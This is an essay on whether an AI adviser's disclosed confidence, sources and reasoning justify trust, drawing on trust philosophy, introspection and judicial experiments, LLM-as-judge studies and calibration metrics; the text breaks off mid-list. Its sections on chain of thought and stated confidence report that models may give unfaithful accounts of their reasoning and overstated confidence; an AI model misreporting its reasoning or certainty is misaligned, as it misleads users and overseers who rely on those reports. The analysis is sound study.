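# Transparency of AI reasoning as a basis for trust in AI advisers and officials

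## What does it mean to trust an AI because it shows its reasoning?

An AI system that answers in ordinary language can attach a probability to its answer, link to supporting documents and write out the steps that led there. Human advisers and officials often do none of this. A doctor gives a diagnosis without a probability, and a benefits office explains a refusal in one line. One could argue from this contrast that the AI deserves more trust, because its judgement is open to inspection and the person's is not. Whether that argument works depends on what trust is, how much a non-expert can learn from the AI's disclosures, and whether the AI only advises or also decides.

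Most such systems run on a large language model. Developers train the model on very large collections of text, and often images, video and code, then train it further so that its output suits the people who use it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as storing a vast amount of information in its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which questions draw out. The model produces text one word or part of a word at a time, based on all the text before it. A chain of thought is the text that a model writes as its reasoning before or while it answers. Because the model takes in its own earlier words, these written steps can change the answer. But they may not contain everything that produced it, because most of the computation never appears as text.

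There are four things a reader might want to see behind an answer:

- The system's confidence, as a probability or a phrase such as "fairly sure". This helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given at 80% turn out right about 80% of the time.
- Its sources.
- Its written reasoning, which is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer.
- The facts about who built and controls the system: who trained it and on what, who pays for it, who can change its instructions. The model is a poor witness here, and the information has to come from the company or from someone with access to the company.

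### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

To rely on something is to act on what it says or does, with or without good grounds. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes reliance from trust. After someone poisons food on a local shop's shelves, customers may keep buying there because they have nowhere else to go. They may also rely on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners. But they have lost trust, which for Baier is reliance on another's good will. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

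Baier first approximates trust as accepting vulnerability to another's "possible but not expected ill will". She also treats it as a three-part relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B usually has some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has overstepped what the parents entrusted to him, however kind his motives. So "do you trust AI?" can't be answered until someone specifies C, which could be a spelling check, a diagnosis or a prison sentence.

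Philosophers disagree about whether software can fill the role of B. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes the philosopher Karen Jones: "Machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". Jones counted firms and government bodies as agents, so her view does not rule out trusting software. Many later philosophers treated vulnerability to betrayal as the defining feature of trust, which would exclude most software, though *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier herself wrote "betrayed, or at least let down", a weaker condition. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a more direct sceptical objection, that a language model continues text without forming beliefs, weighing evidence or having anything at stake, so its output is not a judgement even when it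 is correct. Marchal and colleagues set aside the question of inner belief and look at what the systems do. They hold that an output can be justified if the system reliably tracks the truth.

Much of this dispute can stay open, because the practical question is whether the adviser is trustworthy, not what to call the user's attitude. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, a British Academy briefing (O'Neill and Bardrick 2017), sets out the philosopher Onora O'Neill's three tests of trustworthiness: honesty in claims and commitments, competence at the relevant task, and reliability in both. A person or system can pass all three without being trusted. People can also trust someone who fails the tests, as Bernard Madoff's clients did for almost two decades while he took billions of dollars from them. More trust would not have helped those clients. O'Neill wants both trust and mistrust to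 be well placed.

### Openness and deception

O'Neill had already argued against treating openness as the remedy for mistrust in her BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), which consists of long excerpts from the lectures, describes two decades in which British schools, hospitals and universities published more and more targets, league tables and audits, while reports of public mistrust grew. She argues that openness reduces secrecy, but trust is damaged mainly by deception, which can increase even as secrecy declines. Families and friends, she says, trust one another without disclosing everything. People who know that their words will become public "may massage the truth", for example by writing bland references for employees or playing down sensitive matters in official reports.

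The historical part of O'Neill's argument is weak evidence, by her own account. She doubted that trust had fallen at all, since people told pollsters that they mistrusted hospital consultants and then complained when their operations were late. Her stronger point is that disclosure changes what people write, and that a reader who cannot check a disclosure gains little from it. Both parts of that point apply to AI. A developer who trains a model partly on users' ratings of its displayed reasoning has much the same incentive as an employer writing a reference, which is to produce something that reads well. However, O'Neill reserves "deception" for intentional misleading, and a model's false account of its own reasoning leaves the reader just as badly informed even if nobody intended to mislead.

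She asks for information that its receivers can assess, rather than for more openness. She argues that people place trust well when they can trace a particular claim to a particular source and run some checks on it. Reading extra copies of the same newspaper or citing a favourite website doesn't count as a check. In the 2017 briefing she complains that published material is often not "accessible, intelligible, or assessable" to people with less time or knowledge. By that standard, a long chain of thought can be worse than a curt reason from a human. If a benefits officer writes only "your savings are above the limit", the claimant can compare that with a bank statement, whereas ten pages of machine reasoning about the same claim may contain nothing the claimant can test.

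O'Neill recalls that Socrates refused to publish because written words cannot answer questions. A chatbot can, which is an advantage over a leaflet or an official who never returns calls. But its follow-up answers come from the same system as the first one, so they serve as a check only if the user can compare them with something outside that system.

### How a layperson chooses between experts

Suppose a patient's consultant recommends one treatment and the patient's AI system recommends another. The patient has to decide which to believe without being able to judge the medicine. In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem. The novice has no opinion in the field, or none he is confident in, and Goldman asks what could still justify him in believing one expert over the other. He finds five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other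 experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

An AI's written reasoning is a form of argument, and Goldman is cautious about how much arguments can help a novice. Many of an expert's premises are esoteric, which means that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. He is also badly placed to judge how well they support the conclusion. So he can seldom gain what Goldman calls direct justification, which requires seeing for himself that the premises are true and sufficient. He can still gain indirect justification. If one expert answers every objection and her rival answers none, the novice may infer that she knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman warns that quick and smooth delivery is a poor guide to expertise, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses have it too. Fluency is an even poorer guide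 with language models, because they produce fluent prose whether or not they are right.

Agreement among experts has a trap of its own, which Goldman shows with Bayes' rule. Write X(H) for "expert X believes hypothesis H", and Y(H) likewise for a second expert. How far their agreement should move the novice depends on this product:

$$\frac{P(X(H)\mid H)}{P(X(H)\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y(H)\mid X(H),\,H)}{P(Y(H)\mid X(H),\,\neg H)}$$

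Suppose X believes H 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. The first ratio is then 4, and a novice who started at even odds should move to 80%. If Y is equally good and works independently, the second ratio is also 4, the product is 16, and the novice should reach about 94%. If Y just repeats X, the second ratio is 1 and the novice should stay at 80%. The same holds for any Y who is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, and adding a hundred more like Y changes nothing. Two chatbots trained on much the same text may come close to this case, as may ten cited web pages that all copied one press release.

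Interests are often easier for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by pharmaceutical companies. This is why the list of disclosures includes who built and controls a system. Its maker could have biased an answer even if the confidence, sources and reasoning all look impeccable.

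Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get about an expert. Hardly anyone today could work out whether an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. A novice can therefore check an astronomer's past predictions without learning astronomy, and can check a mechanic's work by seeing whether the car starts. But track records can be hard to get, as they are for a juror, who cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. An AI system is in some ways easier to examine than an individual doctor, since testers can put thousands of questions with known answers to the same version of it. Such a record would be a good reason to trust the system even if it showed no reasoning.

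A further question is whether an AI can be an expert. Goldman requires an expert to have a substantial body of true beliefs and the skill to apply them to new questions. *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026) also requires experience and recognition by others, and denies that a system is an expert just because it solves problems somewhat as people do. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) uses a looser notion, epistemic authority, which is relative to a person and a subject: the authority must actually be in a much better position than that person to reach the truth. On this account, one AI system could be an authority for the patient but not for her consultant. This notion seems the right one to use here, with the condition from *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) that such authority is legitimate where people understand well enough what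 the system can and cannot do.

### Advisers, officials and two kinds of reasons

Goldman's novice can choose whom to believe. People can likewise ignore an adviser's output, but an official's output binds people who did not choose it. If a chatbot tells a tenant that she probably qualifies for housing support, she can ask a charity for a second opinion. If the housing authority's software rejects her claim, she has no support until someone reverses the decision. O'Neill quotes Francis Bacon's remark that the greatest trust between people "is the trust of giving counsel", and she treats informed consent as one hallmark of trust between strangers. The tenant does not consent to the software, and her compliance does not show that she trusts it. O'Neill says that what people do when they have no choice is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. Software meant to advise a caseworker can in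 practice become an official, if the caseworker approves whatever it recommends.

An explanation of a decision identifies what caused it, while a justification gives reasons that would make it right, whatever caused it. Suppose an officer rejects an application because he dislikes the applicant's surname, and then writes that the form was late. If it was late, the refusal may be justified, but his explanation is still false, and he will approve the next late form if he likes the applicant's name.

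Whether a reader needs a good justification or a true explanation depends on what she can check. A mathematician who can follow a proof line by line has direct justification in Goldman's sense, and how the machine arrived at the proof makes no difference to her. A patient who cannot follow the medical argument treats the written reasoning as evidence that the system considered the right things. If the account misrepresents how the system reached its answer, it is worthless to her, and possibly worse than no account. The tenant needs a true explanation even when the justification is good, because without one she cannot tell whether the authority treated her as it treats everyone else.

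### The case for trust, in premises

The argument from the opening can now go into numbered steps, each with the later question that tests it.

1. Human judgement is largely closed to view. The next section tests this by asking how much human decision-makers can tell us about their own reasons.
2. An AI system reports its confidence, its sources and its reasons. Current systems plainly can produce text of this kind. Whether the text amounts to a report of anything is the business of premise 3.
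3. The reports are accurate. Four questions bear on this: whether an AI that claims 90% certainty is right 90% of the time, whether accurate confidence shows honesty, what cited sources prove, and whether written reasoning shows how the system reached its answer.
4. The people who receive the reports can use them. The test is whether people judge AI advice better when they see confidence, sources and reasons.
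5. Therefore the AI deserves more trust than the person.

The conclusion does not quite follow even if we grant all four premises. The premises compare how much each party discloses, but trustworthiness depends on competence, honesty and reliability. A surgeon who cannot explain her judgement but has an excellent record may deserve more trust than a system that perfectly documents its mediocre answers. The final comparison between the system and the silent person therefore needs a further premise, that the AI is at least as competent and reliable as the person or that its openness makes up the difference.

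People may also reach the conclusion without relying on premises 3 and 4. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) describes "deferred trust", in which distrust of human agents leads people to rely instead on AI systems they see as more competent or more neutral. Premise 1 alone doesn't justify this shift, because the opacity of human judgement is a reason to doubt people but has no bearing on how accurate an AI system is.

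The argument needs a stronger version of premise 4 when the AI is an official rather than an adviser. People who receive advice can use a disclosure to decide whether to follow the advice, but people bound by a decision can use a disclosure only if they can challenge the decision on the grounds disclosed and have it changed. This stronger premise raises the questions of what courts and governments have required of automated decisions and what would have to be open in an AI system that governs.

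## How much can human decision-makers tell us about their own reasons?

According to Premise 1, human judgement is largely hidden. But people give reasons when asked, and judges write theirs down, so the premise depends on whether those reasons identify what caused the decision. An experimenter can test this by randomly varying one feature of a situation and keeping the rest the same. If choices change, the feature was a cause and should be among the reasons people give.

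### Explaining a choice

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the classic cases in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was best. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often cannot observe the causes of their choices and instead infer them, using the same common-sense theories an onlooker would use. In several of the experiments, people who had only read a description of the situation guessed much the same reasons that the participants gave.

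The stocking experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Shoppers may have worked from left to right and liked each pair a little better than the last. If so, position influenced their choice by making later pairs seem better, and they reported that impression correctly. Their account would be incomplete, but not made up. There was also no good reason to prefer any pair, so something trivial had to determine their choice.

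Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided the problem of hidden intermediate steps by asking people to explain choices they had not made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), 120 participants picked the more attractive face from each of 15 pairs of photographs. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. When they did not notice, they readily explained the choice, sometimes citing a feature that only the rejected face had.

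The group later got similar results with political opinions, which people may care about more than photographs of strangers. Before the 2010 Swedish election, 162 voters filled in a survey on issues that divided the two main coalitions, and the experimenters secretly altered answers so that the sheet favoured the other side. Hall and colleagues reported in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013) that the voters noticed no more than 22% of the altered answers, and that 92% of them accepted the altered overall score as their own. So people can sincerely give reasons that played no part in a choice. These experiments don't show how often people do this when nobody has tampered with their answers.

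### What judges write and what moves them

Judges might do better, since they have training in giving reasons and time to think. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge gave 50 federal judges the same 20 case files and asked them to sentence each defendant. In an extortion case, one judge chose three years in prison with no fine and another chose 20 years plus a $65,000 fine. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether to imprison the defendant. These differences came from the judges, but some may have favoured deterrence and others rehabilitation, which a judge can say openly, so the disagreement doesn't show that their reasoning was opaque. The study also predates the federal sentencing guidelines of the 1980s.

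To find out whether judges' reasons match the causes of their decisions, researchers have to vary the causes and then read the reasons. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports an experiment that did this with 32 US federal judges. The judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and write brief reasons. A general had organised ammunition, fuel and salaries for an armed group in Bosnia while knowing that it was committing war crimes, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting. His help was not "specifically directed" at the crimes. The parties agreed on the facts and disagreed only about whether the law also required such direction.

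Two features of the case varied at random:

- The precedent. Some judges received an earlier decision of the same court that favoured the specific-direction requirement, and others received one that rejected it.
- The defendant. He was either a Croat who expressed deep regret and later served on a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who had told the court that his only regret about the war was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. None of this bears on whether he aided a crime.

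The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percentage points. According to the study's *Online Appendix*, seven of the 17 judges who were given the Croat's case upheld his conviction, so the gap implies that about 13 of the 15 given the Serb's case upheld his. In their written reasons the judges discussed precedent, the statute and policy but, according to Spamann and Klöhn, not the defendants' characteristics. One judge quoted in the appendix did briefly mention the Croat's remorse, but dismissed it and upheld his conviction.

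Judges on both sides gave competent legal reasons. One held that the favourable precedent settled the question for the defence. Another, with the same precedent and the same defendant, called the relevant passage dicta, meaning remarks that were not needed to decide the earlier case and so do not bind later ones. Both readings are legally defensible, so a reader who sees only one opinion can't tell whether sympathy tipped the decision.

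There are several reasons not to lean too hard on the 45 points:

- With 32 judges, a rough 95% interval runs from about 15 to 75 points.
- Two judges are recorded as acquitting the Croat although their reasons argue for conviction. Correcting those entries makes it nine of 17, which is still far below the figure for the Serb.
- Nationality, remorse and later career all changed together, and the prosecution's brief against the Serb had an extra paragraph urging the court to make a strong statement. Nobody can say which of these did the work.
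- The experiment compares groups. Probably a little under half of the judges would have decided differently had they been given the other man. For the rest, the written reasons may well be the true explanation.

The design also can't separate judges who were unaware of their sympathies from judges who knew and kept quiet. Judges have a motive to keep quiet because they must project a certain image to maintain their legitimacy, as Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020) observe in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*. The paper calls judicial opinions problematic evidence of how judges think. Either way, the defendant gets an incomplete explanation.

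*Judges in the Lab* (2021), the journal version of that paper, extended the experiment to 299 judges in seven countries. The judges also set a prison term, after seeing an example sentence of 10, 25 or 40 years. The precedent again had a barely detectable effect, estimated to be smaller than that of the defendant's attributes or of the arbitrary example. Some judges outside the United States received a disguised version of the tribunal's real judgment on exactly the same facts, which is about as strong as a precedent can be. However, the larger study includes American judges from the first one, so it is not a fully independent replication.

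The best evidence against the sympathy result comes from one of the same researchers. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), Klerman and Spamann report a preregistered experiment in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They varied which state's law applied, whether the judge had to use a fixed rule or an open-ended standard, and which party was sympathetic. They found no evidence of a sympathy effect and at best weak evidence that the law mattered. In a summary for Tobias Lutzi's blog post of the same title (2023), they add that judges leaned somewhat towards plaintiffs under both kinds of law, and that judges who were supposed to apply the modern open-ended standard tended to decide by the older fixed rule.

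The results can be reconciled, since a war criminal who boasts and one who repents may stir up more feeling than two motorists. Still, the claim that sympathy moves judges is less secure than it seemed after the first experiment. The claim that legal sources move them less than their opinions suggest has held up better, at least for contested cases. Spamann and colleagues accept that the effect of law seems beyond doubt in many situations. A benefits officer who checks savings against a fixed limit is in one of those situations, so if she cites the limit when she refuses a claim, it is probably her real reason.

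### The same appeal before a language model

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave the war crimes appeal to GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, but the defendant's character did not. The federal judges had shown the reverse pattern, while law students in the same experiment had shown the same pattern as GPT-4o. Posner and Saran then tried to prompt the model to behave more like a judge, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or telling it to consider sympathy. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), GPT-4o's answers sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. They disclose that another model, Claude, wrote the summary from their paper and that they lightly edited it.

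The model called the defendant's character irrelevant, and changing his character made no difference to its verdict. The human judges' reasons also implied that character was irrelevant, but as a group their decisions did depend on it. This counts in the AI's favour, but a match on one variable is little evidence of whether the rest of the model's written argument produced the verdict.

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, repeated the car accident experiment. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the AI models applied the governing rules with complete consistency and no mistakes. "Mistake" here means any departure from the law as the experimenters understood it. That is a sensible measure under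 a fixed rule, but an open-ended standard is supposed to leave the judge some discretion, so an answer scored as an error may be a permissible use of that discretion.

Both experiments come from the same two researchers, but Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested more models on different cases. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople, lawyers and judges in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice, while people balanced the two. The models' decisions also varied much less than people's. Prompts about sympathy, or requests to predict what judges would do, made the models somewhat less rigid, which is evidence against the suggestion in Posner and Saran's summary that GPT-4o's formalism is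 embedded in its architecture. A model that switches from law to justice when the instruction changes has no settled judicial philosophy, so whoever writes the instruction chooses the one it applies.

Katz and Zamir also found that requiring reasons affected people's responses but had little effect on the models'. So writing reasons can influence a human decision even if the reasons don't fully report its causes. A judge who cannot write a defensible opinion for the result she wants may change the result. Giving reasons would then be useful as a discipline on human decisions, apart from what the reasons tell the reader.

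### Whether stricter rule-following makes a better judge

Posner and Saran take the model's resemblance to law students as a warning. In his lecture, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Experienced judges are presumably better at judging than students, so a model that decides as students do may lack what judges learn on the job. In their summary, Posner and Saran go further and treat departures from formal rules as an essential part of judging.

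This is too generous to the judges in the war crimes experiment. They were deciding, on agreed facts, whether a man was guilty, and the two men had done the same thing. Remorse can properly reduce a sentence, but it doesn't affect whether supplying an army counts as aiding its crimes. There is a long and respectable case for letting judges soften a rule that would produce an injustice nobody intended. A judge who thinks fairness requires such an exception can say so in her opinion, and a higher court can then decide whether she was right. If she leaves that reason out, nobody can appeal against it.

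The model's behaviour deserves some suspicion too. The American judges were given deliberately weak precedents, which the court could distinguish or treat as dicta. Several judges gave good legal grounds for refusing to follow the defence's precedent. Being strongly swayed by a weak precedent is as much a beginner's error as obedience to law. Because the law on the question was unclear, Posner and Saran's claim that the model followed it more accurately than the judges did is hard to establish.

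Posner suggests that the formalism arises because models learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, and not from the motives and institutional pressures behind it. If so, GPT-4o imitates how judges write rather than how they decide. Nobody has shown whether this makes it follow the law more closely than those judges do or miss things that experienced judges know but never write down.

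Consistency is easier to measure than good judgment, and it can make a model's judgment look better than it is. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that all the models tested gave sentences closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, and suggests that well-prompted models can therefore sentence more accurately. But any system that produces sentences near the average will pass that test. If the average judge is too harsh on some group of defendants, a model that reproduces the average will be too harsh on everyone in that group.

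When the rule is clear and the facts are agreed, such as whether a tenant's income is under a threshold, following the rule more strictly is better judging, and the AI results count in AI's favour. They count for much less where the law calls for weighing competing considerations.

### The dispute over a double standard

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics of opaque software hold it to a standard people do not meet. According to Vaassen's summary in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022), they argue that human minds and bureaucracies can be as complex and mysterious as an algorithm, and that we rely on judges and committees without understanding how their brains work. When a hiring committee says that a candidate's references were unconvincing, nobody expects it to also explain what happened in its members'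 brains. On this view, we should ask machines only for the same sort of coarse explanation in terms of reasons.

The experiments above support Zerilli's side more than the argument needs, since even the coarse explanation may omit a cause that affected the outcome. But this is a strange reason to lower the standard for machines, because it would be at least as natural to conclude that we ask too little of people.

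Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2021 that a double standard is justified, and that algorithms should have to meet a higher standard than humans in some kinds of situation. Afrouzi goes further in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, arguing that even an AI that perfectly predicted a good judge's rulings would be an undesirable judge, because its output would come from correlations in legal texts and so could not rest on the kind of rationale that a valid judicial decision requires.

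Suppose a decision rests on a legal rationale if the verdict changes when the legal ground changes and stays the same when something irrelevant changes. By that test, GPT-4o came closer to resting its decisions on the law than the federal judges did. Afrouzi could answer that a judge can at least grasp the rationale and decide because of it, even if she sometimes fails to. That may be true, but a defendant doesn't benefit from a capacity his judge didn't use, and he can't tell from her opinion whether she used it.

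Vaassen calls a system opaque to a person to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. He understands causes in terms of intervention, so that, roughly, X explains Y if changing X while leaving the other causes alone goes along with a change in Y or in its probability. If a system rejects my job application, and better references would have got me the job, my references explain the rejection. I can know this without knowing how the system represents references internally, just as I can use a volume knob without understanding the circuit.

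Vaassen argues that people plan their lives around life-changing decisions. They choose a degree or look for better referees because they expect it to help. Someone who does not know what affects such a decision can't prepare for it, and to that extent loses the ability to shape her own life. This could happen even if the decision came from an algorithm that was accurate, unbiased and open to a second opinion. Vaassen says that the threat is the same whether a human or an AI system makes the decision, so his argument does not hold AI to a higher standard than humans.

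This seems the best of the positions, partly because it can be applied directly to the evidence. Spamann and Klöhn ran the intervention that Vaassen describes. They changed the defendant but not the legal question, and the verdicts changed. By Vaassen's definition, the judges were opaque to the two defendants, even if their written opinions were clear.

The argument from autonomy, though, only explains why I should know about causes that I can do something about. A defendant who learned that remorse helps could express some, sincerely or not. If he learned that his nationality had counted against him, he could only complain that the decision was unfair. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, report a similar distinction in work on algorithmic decisions. A list of changes that would produce a different result is useful to someone whom the system assessed correctly,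 but a person whose data were wrong needs an appeal. So the common standard for humans and machines should cover both what the person could change next time and what she could dispute now.

### Cross-examination, punishment and analogy

Defenders of human decision-makers can reply that although a person may be opaque, we can question her, punish her if she abuses her position, and understand her because she is like us. The experiments weaken each of these points to a different degree.

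Questioning is least effective at finding hidden causes. The shoppers who chose the right-hand stockings denied, apparently in good faith, that position had influenced them, even when asked directly. The voters in Sweden defended answers they had never given. Even a skilled cross-examiner would have found both groups confident and consistent, and losing parties do not ordinarily get to cross-examine the judge. Questioning can still test the facts and the argument. If an official says that a form arrived late, someone can ask for the postmark. That check works whether or not the official understands her own motives, and it also works on a machine's stated grounds.

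The threat of punishment still gives us some reason to trust human officials. An official who could be dismissed has a reason not to take bribes or invent evidence, since she knows when she is doing it. But the threat can't deter an influence she is unaware of, and nobody can punish her for one that goes undetected. No disciplinary body could have shown from a single verdict in the war crimes case that sympathy played a role. Punishment also makes somebody answerable for the decision. Posner seems to have this in mind when he says that if a close case comes down to a coin toss, he wants a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it". With an AI system, the sanction has to fall on the developer or the agency that uses it, which is possible only if the law defines in advance what each is responsible for.

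Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 responses to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. The respondents treated challenges to algorithmic decisions as needing the same processes as challenges to human ones. Most respondents came from universities and companies, so their responses are weak evidence of what the public wants. Using the same processes still seems the right starting point, but they were built for errors that show up in a single case file.

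People find understanding by analogy the most convincing, but it performs badly. Spamann and Klöhn described the experiment to law professors and asked what would affect the judges. The professors expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. They shared the judges' biology, training and culture, and still got the order wrong. Nisbett and Wilson's onlookers show how this can happen. When people explain others' decisions by imagining themselves in the same position, they use the same theory of human motives as the decision-maker, so the two agree even when the theory is wrong. Analogy can still help rule things out. A tenant can be fairly sure that a human official will not treat a stray comma in her application as evidence of fraud, but she has less reason to be sure that a model won't.

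One judge's quirk affects only the people who come before her, while a single AI system can repeat its error for everyone. But testers can check the system without relying on its account of its reasons, by giving it the same appeal a thousand times and changing only the defendant's name. They can't do this with a particular judge, who would remember the first hearing. Researchers needed dozens of volunteers to find a hidden influence on judges, and they still could not tell any individual defendant whether it had affected his case.

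## When an AI says it is 90% sure, is it right 90% of the time?

Testers can check an AI's stated confidence by counting how many of its "90%" answers were right. A single answer is not enough to judge by, since even a perfectly calibrated adviser gets one in ten of those wrong.

### Measuring calibration and resolution

Suppose an adviser answers $n$ questions. Write $p_i$ for the stated probability that answer $i$ is right, and let $y_i$ be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. To get the expected calibration error (ECE), testers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence. In each bin $b$, containing $n_b$ answers, they take the gap between the average confidence $\bar p_b$ and the share of right answers $\bar y_b$. They then average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

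$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar p_b-\bar y_b\right|$$

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, needs no bins:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Zero is perfect on both. Suppose three advisers each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Adviser A reports 70% confidence on every question. B reports 90% on 50 questions and gets 45 of them right, then reports 50% on the other 50 and gets 25 right. C reports 95% on every question.

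| Adviser | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.2725 | 0.50 |

The last column measures resolution, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at separating the two.

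A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is of little use. Someone with time to check 50 of A's answers can only pick at random, and will find about 15 of the 30 errors. With B, she would check the answers given at 50% and find 25. C's confidence is no less useful than A's for finding errors. Anyone who knows C's record can easily correct for its overconfidence by reading "95%" as "70%", which makes C equivalent to A, but relabelling cannot make A or C equivalent to B.

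Unlike ECE, the Brier score is proper, meaning that an adviser minimizes its expected penalty by stating the true probability that its answer is right. If that probability is $p$ and the adviser states $q$, the expected penalty is $p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$. With ECE, by contrast, an adviser can score zero just by always stating its average accuracy, as A does. But the Brier score also rewards accuracy, so a low score doesn't prove good calibration.

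### Three ways to get a number out of a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and testers with access can read off the probabilities for the answer it gave. For longer answers, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, take the geometric mean over the $m$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_m$ of an answer to question $x$:

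$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log P(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1},x)\right)$$

The averaging stops long answers from scoring low for their length alone. But the score measures the probability of a wording, not the probability that the answer is right. A model that splits its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" may give neither a high score. Written reasoning causes a further problem, which Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) encountered in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is very likely to follow whether or not C is right.

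Another method is to ask the same question several times with some randomness, group the answers that mean the same thing, and use the largest group's share as the confidence. If eight of ten answers are Paris, the confidence is 80%. Outsiders can do this without access to the model's internals, though ten answers take ten times as much computation as one. The method also misses any error the model makes every time. For example, a model that learned a popular myth from its training text may repeat it in all ten answers.

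The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is, and this produces the number that users normally see. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that most stated values were multiples of five between 80% and 100%, a pattern the models may have learned from human writing. GPT-4's stated confidence was only slightly better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.627, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

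Studies comparing stated confidence with token probabilities have reached different conclusions. Michael and colleagues found that for GPT-4o and two Llama models, stated confidence was about as well calibrated as token probabilities, and often slightly better. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above token-based confidence on the same answers, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. Because confidence cannot exceed 100%, a gap of at least 60 points means those models answered no more than 40% of the questions correctly. The rest of this section is mainly about stated confidence, since ordinary users seldom have anything else.

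### How the answer changes with the questions

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, most of them released in 2025, and registered their plan in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. But most of them were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, and overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test.

The LifeEval test is designed to vary only the difficulty of the question. A model is given a person's sex and minimum age, then estimates the age at death and gives the probability that its estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probability comes from official life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average stated probability was 34.2%, compared with a true probability of 9.6%. For the 20-year range, it was 80.5%, compared with 92.0%.

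Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and changes less than accuracy does when the difficulty changes, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Models marketed as reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval than the others, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 against 0.150.

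Newer models show the same dependence on the questions. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions of four kinds:

- physical puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
- calculations in which one rounding slip gives a plausible wrong answer
- recall of a particular word in a well-known book
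- facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day

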